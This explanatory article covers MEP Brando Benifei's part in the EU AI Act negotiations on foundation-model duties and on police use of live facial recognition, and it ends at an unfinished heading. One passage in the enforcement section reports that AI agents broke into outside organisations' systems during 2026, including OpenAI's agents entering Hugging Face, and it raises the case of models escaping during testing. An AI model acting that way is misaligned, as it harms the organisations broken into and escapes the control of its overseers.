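# Brando Benifei in the EU AI Act negotiations: foundation models and biometric surveillance

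## Benifei's role and the position Parliament gave him

Brando Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament (MEP) from the Socialists and Democrats (S&D), Parliament's main centre-left group. He and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian MEP from the liberal group Renew Europe, led Parliament's work on the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. In the second half of 2023, they negotiated the law's final text with member states' governments.

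In the last weeks of those talks, negotiators still disagreed about whether companies that build large models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, should have legal duties and be fined for ignoring them. They also disagreed about when police may use facial recognition in public places. The facial recognition dispute had two parts, because live camera feeds and recorded footage raise different problems and ended up under different rules.

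### What the AI Act regulates

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal was to regulate uses of AI, with stricter rules for those that could do more harm, and the final law (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) keeps that design. In its current overview of the Act, the Commission distinguishes four levels of risk.

The strictest level is a ban on nine practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The ban also covers live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions. Lawmakers added the ninth practice, using AI to generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, in 2026, and that ban applies from 2 December of that year.

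High-risk uses are legal with conditions. They include software that sorts job applications, tools that help police judge how reliable evidence is, and systems that identify a shoplifter after the event. Developers must assess and reduce the risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and make sure that a human can oversee the system. Parliament and the governments amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The high-risk duties do not apply yet and now start on 2 December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as lifts and toys.

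Lighter rules cover systems such as chatbots, which must make clear to people that they are talking to a machine. Spam filters and video games have no special rules.

Police cannot use a banned technology unless an exception applies, but they can use one listed as high-risk, with safeguards.

Foundation models fit this scheme badly because it assigns risk levels to uses, and a model that can write code, summarise court rulings and chat with teenagers has no single use to classify. The final law therefore has separate rules for the models themselves. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not cover them, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support*. MEPs added them in the months before Parliament's vote.

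### How a trilogue works

To pass most EU laws, the Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, in which the governments of the member states sit, must adopt exactly the same text. They work out that text in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators for Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which began informally in the 1990s and are now the normal way to make European law. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 such meetings in the 2019–2024 term.

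The negotiators work from a four-column document. Three columns hold the positions of the three institutions, and the fourth holds compromise wording, which the negotiators add and revise as they go. Staff handle the more technical points in separate meetings and leave the politically difficult ones to the politicians. A full set of compromises is called a "provisional agreement" and still needs formal approval. In Parliament, the responsible committees vote on it as a single package, and then the full chamber (the plenary) votes. MEPs may still propose amendments at that point, but if one passes, the talks with the Council have to reopen, which gives MEPs a strong reason not to change the deal.

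Benifei and Tudorache were co-rapporteurs, so they shared the job of steering the bill through Parliament. Two committees were responsible for the bill, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties, justice and home affairs. The country that holds the Council's rotating presidency negotiates for the EU's governments. Spain took over the presidency on 1 July 2023, and Carme Artigas, its secretary of state for digitalisation and artificial intelligence, led for the Council in the final round. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, represented the Commission.

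The Parliament Magazine describes the Commission as "a mediator of sorts" in these meetings, but Del Monte reports one expert's view that it often goes further and defends its own original draft. This could matter for facial recognition, because the Commission's draft had exceptions for police that Parliament wanted to remove.

Formally, Benifei could not decide very much on his own. Rapporteurs lead Parliament's negotiating team and have a large say over what it offers and refuses, but a committee chair or vice-chair presides over the team, and every political group may send a "shadow rapporteur" to follow the file and sit in on the talks. Benifei also had an equal partner in Tudorache, who came from a different group. The team starts from a mandate, the negotiating position that Parliament has voted for, and must report back to the committees after each trilogue.

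Parliament's negotiators can give up parts of the mandate if they can then win the votes on the result. A co-rapporteur who finds a compromise too weak can argue against it or decline to recommend it, but he has no veto. Benifei's stated aims, the position Parliament voted for, and the deal the team accepted can therefore differ.

It is also hard to know who said what in the trilogues. Del Monte quotes a judgment in which an EU court complained of "the absence of detailed and uniform minutes" of such meetings. Accounts of the AI Act talks rely heavily on participants' public statements and on what they or others passed to journalists, and participants have some interest in how the negotiation looks.

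### The terms in dispute

A **foundation model** is a model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, can power a chatbot, a translation service or a tool for lawyers. This was the usual term in the 2023 talks, but the final law uses "general-purpose AI model", which Article 3 defines as a model that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. For most purposes, the two terms cover the same models. The Act sets extra duties for models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

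**Remote biometric identification** means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily traits with a database. For example, cameras in a railway station might check every passer-by's face against a police watch list. Unlocking a phone with your face does not count, because the phone only checks that you are who you claim to be. According to Recital 17 in the European Commission's text, which explains the definition, such checks are left out because they are likely to have only a minor effect on people's rights, while remote systems can process large numbers of people who have done nothing to take part.

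**Real-time identification** works on live footage. For example, station cameras could recognise a wanted man and alert police while he is still on the platform. **Post identification** works on recorded footage, as when detectives run a thief's face from last week's shop video through a database.

Under Article 3, identification is real-time if the capture, comparison and match all happen "without a significant delay". Short delays still count as real-time, so that nobody can avoid the rules by holding footage back for a few minutes. Everything else is post identification. The definition doesn't specify how many minutes or hours make a delay significant, which matters because live use falls under a ban and recorded use mostly does not.

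### The votes of May and June 2023

Parliament settled its position in two steps, first in committee and then in plenary. On 11 May 2023 the two committees approved a draft mandate by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*. Benifei said at the time that he wanted a large majority in the plenary as well, so that the negotiators could start with "a strong and clear mandate".

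The most vulnerable part of the draft was its complete ban on live facial recognition in public places. The European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament, wanted exceptions for police, but lost a separate committee vote on this. It did win a concession allowing police to search recorded footage to prosecute serious crimes, if a court authorised it. Other groups thought that settled the matter. But a week before the plenary vote, the EPP tabled amendments to bring back exceptions for live use. Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'* describes this as a surprise to the rest of Parliament.

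In the debate on 13 June, Geoffroy Didier, a French EPP member, accused the left and the centre of putting ideology before the safety of children and the fight against terrorism. Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian member of Benifei's S&D group, answered that people who wanted to hide from such cameras would manage it and that innocent people would suffer the consequences. Both arguments came up again in the talks with governments.

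On 14 June the plenary adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. It kept the full ban on live identification and, in a separate vote, rejected EPP exceptions that would have let police use the technology to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack and find suspects wanted under a European arrest warrant. *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces*, a Euronews report by Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso, gives that vote as 335 to 235. MEPs also rejected, by 327 to 233, a passage in which the EPP argued that the benefits of live identification could outweigh its risks in extraordinary circumstances.

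Before the vote, Benifei told the chamber that Parliament was showing the rest of the world how to protect democracy and support innovation at the same time, according to the verbatim record, *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (European Parliament, 2023). Afterwards he said, "I think we have made history today," as Agence Europe reported in *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*. He was less pleased with the EPP's late amendments. "It's better to respect pacts," he told reporters. "Otherwise, you lose face." Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* reproduces in full the statement in which he promised to "fight to protect our position" in the negotiations with the Council.

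He also suggested that the rules for foundation models could take effect early, before the 2024 European elections. He made clear that this was his personal opinion, and it was not in Parliament's mandate.

Of the MEPs who voted for or against the text as a whole, about 95% were in favour, compared with about 59% on the live ban. Governments that wanted exceptions for police could see that some 235 MEPs wanted them too. There was no comparable split on foundation models. Tudorache said the day before the vote that all the political groups agreed on those rules. So although Benifei had won both votes, he went into the talks with a broader majority on models than on live facial recognition.

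### Where the three institutions stood

Parliament's mandate would have required developers of foundation models to assess and reduce the risks of their models, and would have fined those who failed to. It would have banned anyone from using live biometric identification in public places. It would also have banned biometric identification from recorded footage, except in court-approved searches for serious crimes.

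The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules for foundation models, and it banned live identification by police with three exceptions, much like those the EPP tried to restore. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 also had exceptions for police, left recorded footage out of the ban, and exempted national security from the whole Act, according to a summary by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's site. The governments added a new title on general-purpose AI, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Council general approach on AI Act including local operations requirement*. But they did so less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, before most of the political argument about such models had started.

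### Timeline

- **14 June 2023:** Parliament adopts its mandate. Tudorache asks for the file to go back to the committees for negotiation, and the first trilogue takes place that evening, with Sweden still in the Council presidency.
- **1 July 2023:** Spain takes over the presidency and aims for a deal by the end of the year.
- **18 November 2023:** France, Germany and Italy propose codes of conduct in place of statutory rules for foundation models.
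- **8 December 2023:** Negotiators reach a provisional agreement late at night, after three days of talks. The page *Artificial intelligence act*, from the Council of the EU, has 9 December as the date.
- **13 March 2024:** Parliament approves the agreed text.
- **21 May 2024:** The Council formally adopts it.
- **1 August 2024:** The AI Act enters into force, though most of its rules do not apply yet.
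- **2 February 2025:** The original eight bans begin to apply, including the one on live identification by police.
- **2 August 2025:** The rules for general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **2 August 2026:** The Commission's AI Office gains the power to enforce the model rules, including with fines.

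## Foundation models: binding duties or codes of conduct

Parliament's mandate put the duties of foundation-model developers in a new Article 28b. It applied to every foundation model, large or small, including models that developers gave away under open-source licences. Before releasing a model, a developer would have had to:

- identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, with help from independent experts, and document the risks that remained
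- check its training data for problems such as bias
- test the model's performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity
- limit its energy use
- write documentation for companies that build products on the model
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

Developers of generative models, which produce text or images, would also have had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

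MEPs wanted to deal with faults at the source. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) cites Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German EPP member Axel Voss, who described this as looking at the whole "value chain". Any language bias in a model may pass to every product built on it, so it makes sense to look for bias early.

### The talks break down

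At the trilogue of 24 October 2023, the negotiators moved towards a tiered approach, with some duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most powerful. This approach already required less than Article 28b, but its duties would still have been legally binding.

Spain followed on 7 November with a draft on enforcement, which the law firm Akin summarised in *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). Under the draft, only the Commission would investigate breaches of certain duties, and it could demand access to a model, order changes and impose sanctions. "High-impact" models would also undergo red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

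The talks collapsed three days later. France and Germany wanted to drop the planned rules, arguing that they would hurt European companies such as the French start-up Mistral, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament's representatives left the technical meeting of 10 November early. Table.Media reported that they walked out together because the Spanish presidency had no clear negotiating mandate. The two accounts are consistent, since Spain could hardly make promises for the Council while two of its largest members objected. Zenner later said that when he left the room, he would have given the Act at most a 10% chance.

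On 15 November, Benifei described a possible solution in which negotiators would take the foundation-model rules out of the text and leave them to a future AI body and to implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts once a law exists. "But delegating is not the desired scenario," he added, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Parliament has no vote on implementing acts, so it would have lost most of its influence over the rules. At a conference that week, though, he suggested that the new AI Office could settle some details of governance later, so he seems to have been willing to delegate details but not the duties themselves.

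### The case for self-regulation

On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated their joint paper, which proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", as quoted by Rinke in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*. The Decoder explains that the code would bind companies that signed up to it, so the plan was less binding than "mandatory" suggests.

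Developers would publish model cards, which describe what a model can do, where it fails and what its makers intend it for. A European body would help to write guidelines and could check that companies followed them. There would be no sanctions at first, and governments could introduce them later only for repeated breaches of the code.

The Act was supposed to regulate uses of AI, and the three governments made a serious case that "the inherent risks lie in the application of AI systems" and not in the technology. If a bank uses a language model to decide who gets a loan, for example, the bank's system is high-risk under the Act whoever built the model. The bank knows its customers and what the system is for, but the model's developer may not. Duties on the developer could then mean paying for precautions that most uses of the model don't need.

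They also objected to "un-tested norms". In 2023 researchers had no agreed way to measure whether a general model was dangerous, and a bad test is harder to remove from a statute than from a code. The governments had already endorsed a voluntary code through the G7's Hiroshima process and wanted the European code to follow the same principles.

Bertuzzi (2024) reports that the three countries also did not want to hold back Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha, which might challenge the American leaders. Mistral was less than a year old, and a fixed compliance cost is a much larger share of a start-up's budget than of Google's. One earlier idea was a code that bound only the large, mostly American providers, but the three governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less.

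### Parliament's answer

According to Bertuzzi, MEPs thought it unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI while leaving the burden to smaller companies. This makes concern for start-ups a reason to impose binding duties on the developers of foundation models. Far more European companies build products on these models than train them, and a company that rents access to GPT-4 cannot inspect the model's training data or fix its faults. If the developer has no legal duties, its customers are responsible for a model they do not control.

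Benifei's reply focused on enforcement. "We are not prepared to accept light self-regulation for the most powerful models," he told the Italian news agency ANSA on 23 November (Briganti, *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*). He wanted "clear obligations" with sanctions, and said the three-country proposal contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules". He cited OpenAI as proof of unstable governance at companies that build powerful models, because its board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and taken him back within days.

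The example supports part of his case because, unlike a legal duty, a voluntary promise may lapse when the managers who made it leave. But it does not address the objection that nobody yet knew which tests to require. Parliament's negotiators soon proposed a better answer to that objection, which was to make binding rules that could be changed.

Benifei also told ANSA that he was open to limiting these rules to models for general use, and he rejected self-regulation for "the most powerful models". By then he was no longer insisting that all of Article 28b apply to every foundation model.

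### From codes alone to codes plus duties

The sides met again on 27 November but made no progress, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Parliament's negotiators accepted a code of conduct, provided it came with basic duties for model providers and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. They also suggested criteria that regulators could update as the technology changed, and an exemption for models used in fundamental research. The Spanish presidency, which had drafted powers to sanction developers a few weeks earlier, answered that it would not go beyond codes of conduct.

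The Commission then offered a text that combined legal duties, stricter for riskier models, with codes to complement them. The negotiators provisionally accepted something close to this on 7 December, after a first session of 22 hours, according to Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions*. They then turned to law enforcement, on which they still disagreed widely.

In Parliament's press release on the agreement, Benifei promised that Parliament would watch over "effective rules for the most powerful models". Bertuzzi reports that France spent January 2024 looking for enough allies to change or even block the text, but Germany decided to support it and Italy chose not to oppose it. The ambassadors of all 27 countries approved it on 2 February. France attached conditions, including that the EU should reassess how it decides which models pose a systemic risk.

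### What the law requires

| | Parliament's mandate | Three-country paper | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Every foundation model | Models whose developers sign the code | Every general-purpose model, with an upper tier for systemic risk (Articles 51 and 52) |
| **Duties for all** | Risk reduction, data checks, testing, documentation, registration | Model cards | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy, a public summary of training content (Article 53); a representative in the EU for foreign providers (Article 54) |
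| **Extra duties** | None, because the main duties already covered all models | None | Model evaluation, assessment and reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity (Article 55) |
| **Open-source models** | Same duties | No separate regime | Exempt from the two documentation duties and from Article 54, unless they pose systemic risk |
| **Codes** | No substitute for the duties | The main instrument | A voluntary way to show compliance (Article 56) |
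| **Sanctions** | Fines | Only later, after repeated breaches | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |

Parliament got binding rules, and the Commission can fine companies that break them, but it had to accept a narrower reach. The Act's model rules require a provider below the upper tier to document its model, but not to look for dangers or reduce them. The mandate's requirements to check training data for bias and to involve independent experts did not become general duties either.

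How much this matters depends on where the upper tier begins. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs there if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic sums that computers do. There is a common way to estimate this figure:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction and four to correct the model.

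Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is below the threshold, so the provider has only the basic duties. It is still 63 times the 10^23 operations that the Commission uses as a guide to whether something counts as a general-purpose model at all, a figure given in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. With 400 billion parameters and the same data, the result is different:

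6 × (400 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 3.6 × 10^25

This provider must also evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Under Article 28b, both providers would have had to deal with their models' risks.

The threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite the computing power used to train it, as the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge explains, and the Commission can place a smaller model in the upper tier. Computing power is easy to count before release, but it is a rough guide to danger. The 70-billion-parameter model would cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens, but there is no reason to expect it to become dangerous at exactly that point.

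The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million. The €15 million limit applies when turnover is below €500 million.

The copy of the Act published by the compliance firm Prighter still contained the 10^25 figure in July 2026. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and a review was among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had not committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The governments' warning about untested norms seems fairly well founded here. However, the fixed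 threshold has partly favoured Parliament, because it brings more models under the strict duties as developers use more computing power. Better training methods have the opposite effect, since they let developers build more capable models below the threshold.

### The code of practice

Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks but does not specify how. The Act leaves the method to the code of practice, which 13 independent experts drafted with comments from more than 1,000 participants. This was part of the delegation that Benifei had resisted in November 2023, and in March 2025 he objected to the result.

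Benifei and seven others who had worked on the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories included Carme Artigas, who had negotiated against him for the Council, Voss, and another former EPP negotiator. They complained that the draft made it voluntary to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and insisted that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

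The signatories argued that high capabilities determine which models belong in the upper tier, but that once a model is there, its provider must examine all the systemic risks the Act covers. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3 mentions fundamental rights. They accused the drafters of confusing the test for entering the tier with the range of risks to be examined, so that providers only had to examine risks arising from extreme capabilities. The drafters had some basis for their reading, because the same definition describes systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. But the letter is hard to dismiss as one side's reinterpretation, because lead negotiators for both Parliament and the Council signed it.

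The political climate had also changed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) describes a code caught between rules from the previous Commission's term and a new drive to simplify EU law. Several industries asked for a pause in the Act, but the Commission refused to pause its legal deadlines.

Benifei had mixed views on the final code, published on 10 July 2025. He and Michael McNamara, the Irish MEP who co-chairs Parliament's working group on AI with him, called it a compromise and a "necessary first layer of protection", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. But Benifei and other MEPs also complained that the Commission had allowed late cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on risk. They asked why most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft when Parliament had not been consulted, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version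 of general-purpose AI code of practice*. The technology lobby group CCIA Europe complained instead that the code still put a disproportionate burden on providers.

Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the code, according to the European Commission. Mistral and Aleph Alpha, whose prospects had worried the French and German governments, signed as well. A company that refuses to sign still has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

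### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. In the meantime the AI Office held technical talks with providers about their practices. France, Germany and Italy had wanted an initial period without sanctions, and in this limited sense they got one. For models already on the market when the duties began, the rules become enforceable in August 2027, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

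The amending law of July 2026 left these dates unchanged, and enforcement of the model rules began on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The Commission can now request documents, gain access to models for testing, order changes and impose fines.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their Article 55 duties. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside testers and how they monitor models after release. She also confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*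 that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. Many had published little or nothing about their training data.

A request for information is a preliminary step, but a company that ignores one can eventually face a fine. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

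The threat followed several incidents that summer in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into outside organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had entered Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. By October the Commission was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. In 2023 the negotiators had mostly argued about models that companies put on the market.

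The AI Office's resources are another weakness. The think tank Pour Demain found its planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Voss has also criticised enforcement so far, saying companies are not doing enough to keep control of their models.

### Benifei's call for liability rules

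Even a €300 million fine would not compensate anyone harmed by a model. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive on AI liability to make it easier for victims to claim damages, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal, citing the lack of agreement on a text. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that Benifei and Voss, who come from rival political groups, then asked the Commission to bring back an updated version.

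The agent incidents revived interest in the idea. In October 2026, Benifei and Jahangir discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal and the case for a new European approach in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026). One difficulty is how to divide responsibility between a model's developer and the companies that build on it or use it. This resembles the 2023 dispute, in which governments wanted to regulate applications and Parliament wanted the developer to answer for the model. Another difficulty is harm during testing, when the victim may have no contract with the developer and may never have used its product.

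The Socialists and Greens called for liability legislation in a plenary debate on 22 October. Arba Kokalari, the Swedish EPP member who had led Parliament's work on the amending law, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Virkkunen had made much the same argument about autonomous agents at a summit in Dublin the week before.

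## Live facial recognition: from a full ban to a ban with exceptions

Parliament gave up more of its mandate on live facial recognition than on foundation models. Benifei had accepted police exceptions in principle at least a month before the final deal, although he is often remembered for opposing them.

### What Benifei promised

In October 2022, eight months before Parliament voted on its mandate, Benifei and Tudorache proposed deleting every exception from the Commission's draft ban. They also wanted the ban to cover recorded footage, and private and online spaces as well as public ones, according to Ancona, who followed the talks for the campaign group The Good Lobby. The EPP objected. In December the Council asked for more exceptions than the Commission had proposed.

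Between those two events, Benifei co-hosted a meeting in Parliament with Reclaim Your Face, a coalition of NGOs that wanted to outlaw "biometric mass surveillance". Biometric Update's *Newest leak of EU's AI Act doesn't satisfy naysayers on biometric surveillance* dates the meeting to 8 November 2022. Patrick Breyer, the German Pirate Party MEP who moderated it, reported "several commitments" to refuse any trilogue deal without such a ban. But Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* doesn't name who made them, and it quotes a narrower promise from Benifei, that he would do his best to "have a complete ban in the Parliament".

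This was a promise about Parliament's own position, and he kept it in June 2023. He also said Parliament needed to be "very comprehensive" in what it proposed because the Council had "a very different stance", which suggests he saw the full ban at least partly as an opening position. The broader pledge was vague, since a law that bans live identification with exceptions still contains a ban.

Svenja Hahn, a German liberal MEP, warned the same meeting that the ban might not survive, because governments wanted these tools. She said only Germany opposed them in the Council, and did so because its coalition agreement required it.

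### The trade of November 2023

On 3 November 2023 the co-rapporteurs' offices circulated a text that replaced the full ban with strict conditions, according to ID Tech's *Compromise AI Act Would Drop Biometric Ban* (2023). The Spanish presidency had already proposed something similar. Police could use live facial recognition to look for victims of certain serious crimes, or for suspects if the crime carried a maximum sentence of at least five years. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* lists the crimes, including terrorism, murder, rape, kidnapping and trafficking in people, drugs or weapons.

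In return, Parliament would get bans on scraping faces from the internet, on sorting people by sensitive traits, and on emotion recognition at work and in schools. Akin's *Progress on Biometric Identification in the Draft EU AI Act Negotiations* (2023) calls the compromise a potential breakthrough. By contrast, Digital Watch's *Leading MEPs push back on EU AI rulebook's law enforcement section* presents the co-rapporteurs' document as resistance to governments that wanted more freedom for their police. Both descriptions are fair, because the co-rapporteurs conceded exceptions but kept them narrow.

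Twelve days later, Benifei told a conference that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*. His statement is consistent with the November text only if a narrow exception requiring a judge's approval respects those rights, which the campaigners he had stood beside a year earlier did not believe.

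He was more open about the concession on 6 December, shortly before the last trilogue began. He said negotiators had to make "some openings" to the Council's requests, with "independent supervision so that the state does not control itself" (Baccini (2023), in *22 hours not enough*).

### The last days of the talks

During that trilogue the Council presented a text with its demands on police use of AI, which the German news site netzpolitik.org obtained and published in full. Henning, citing Euractiv, writes in *The Member States' Wish List* that Tudorache seems to have supported the demands for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the leader of Benifei's own S&D group. Her party governed Spain and wanted a successful end to the country's Council presidency. Benifei opposed the demands, and Parliament's team eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

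This account is second-hand, and Henning hedges it. It also concerns the Council's whole package, which would have let police sort people by race or religion in some cases. So it is evidence that Benifei held out against the package, but not that he was still seeking a full ban on live identification.

On 8 December, 70 civil society groups and 34 experts urged the negotiators not to "trade away our rights", in a letter published in Amnesty International's *NGOs and experts warn AI Act negotiators* (2023). After the deal, Agence Europe reported that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed on foundation models, but that the Council had the advantage on security.

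### How the texts differ

Parliament's mandate banned all live identification by anyone, including shops and football clubs. The Council's text and the final Article 5(1)(h) limit the ban to use "for the purpose of law enforcement" (the wording varies slightly), so it doesn't cover private users.

The table compares the three texts that allowed exceptions.

| | Co-rapporteurs' text, November 2023 | Council's leaked text, December 2023 | AI Act |
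|---|---|---|---|
| **Purposes** | Finding victims of listed crimes; locating suspects | Finding victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation; preventing imminent threats to life or foreseeable terrorist attacks; locating or identifying people in investigations of listed crimes | Much the same, plus the search for missing persons; the third purpose covers only suspects |
| **Crimes** | A short list, with a maximum sentence of at least five years | 19 entries, at least four years | 16 entries, at least four years (Annex II) |
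| **Who authorises** | A judicial authority | A judicial authority | A judicial authority, or an independent administrative authority whose decisions are binding |
| **Urgent cases** | Approval can follow within 48 hours | Police must ask for approval within 48 hours | Police must ask for approval within 24 hours |
| **Impact assessment** | Before use | Before use, but later in urgent cases | Always before use |
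| **Registration in the EU database** | Before use | Before use, but later in urgent cases | Before use, but later in urgent cases |

The final list of crimes leaves out three of the Council's entries (computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods) and keeps the other 16 almost unchanged. Verfassungsblog, a blog on constitutional law, points out that none of the 16 has a common European definition. For example, the same act may count as rape, and so justify a live search, in one country but not in another.

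The four-year threshold is meant to keep out minor offences, according to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, but it may not exclude every case that critics found absurd. The campaign network EDRi had complained that the Commission's draft would allow the use of cameras to find people who smuggle exotic plants (EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023)). Environmental crime is still on the list, so such searches could remain possible in countries where this smuggling carries four years in prison.

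Under both the Council's text and the Act, police can rely on the exceptions only if their country has passed a law specifying the purposes and crimes for which they may use live facial recognition. A country may allow fewer uses than the Act permits, or none. Police must report each use to the national market surveillance authority, which checks compliance with the Act. The final text also requires them to report it to the data protection authority.

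The Council's text, however, gave the Commission "systemic oversight and control" of live identification, with power to open inquiries. Under Article 5, the Commission only has to publish annual reports, so it must rely on its general power to take a country to court for breaking EU law. Compared with the Council's text, Parliament won a shorter crime list, a tighter deadline and a firmer duty to assess the effects on people's rights, but the independent supervision that Benifei wanted is weaker at EU level.

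### A suspect in a railway station

Suppose police are looking for a man who robbed a jeweller's at gunpoint. They have a clear picture of his face and think he will try to leave the city by train. They want to connect the station's cameras to facial recognition software.

The station is a publicly accessible space and the search is live, so the ban applies unless the police meet every condition:

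1. **Purpose.** They want to locate a suspect, which is a permitted purpose. "Organised or armed robbery" is in Annex II, and it normally carries a maximum sentence well above four years.
2. **National law.** The country must have a law that allows live identification for this purpose and this crime. Otherwise the search is illegal, however serious the robbery.
3. **Impact assessment and registration.** The police must already have assessed how the system affects fundamental rights. They must also have registered it, although registration can wait in an emergency. Police systems go into a non-public part of the database.
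4. **Authorisation.** A judge or independent authority must find the search necessary and proportionate, and limit it to certain people, places and times. If the train leaves in ten minutes, the police can start at once and ask within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.
5. **The match.** Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They cannot take a decision that harms him legally, such as an arrest, solely because the software found a match.

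The last condition matters because even a small error rate produces many false matches in a crowd. If 100,000 people walk through the station and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, it flags 10 innocent people. Even if it also flags the robber, only one alarm in 11 is correct.

If the man had smashed shop windows during a protest, the police could not use live facial recognition to find him, even if national law punished vandalism with more than four years in prison, because vandalism is not in Annex II. If he had set a car on fire, the Council's text might have allowed the search, because it listed arson. Under the final Act, police would need to show that the fire also amounted to a listed crime, such as terrorism or sabotage.

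The ban doesn't apply if the jeweller's shop runs the cameras to keep known thieves out and does not act for the police, though Parliament's mandate would have banned that use outright. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* leaves such uses to Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 9 generally forbids companies to process biometric data to identify people, with exceptions such as explicit consent, which a shop can hardly get from everyone who walks in. The AI Act's high-risk duties will also cover such a system from December 2027.

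It can even be unclear which spaces count as public. Hojsík, Ódor and colleagues (2024), a group of 17 MEPs, asked the Commission to explain where publicly accessible spaces end, for example around schools.

### Should police have exceptions?

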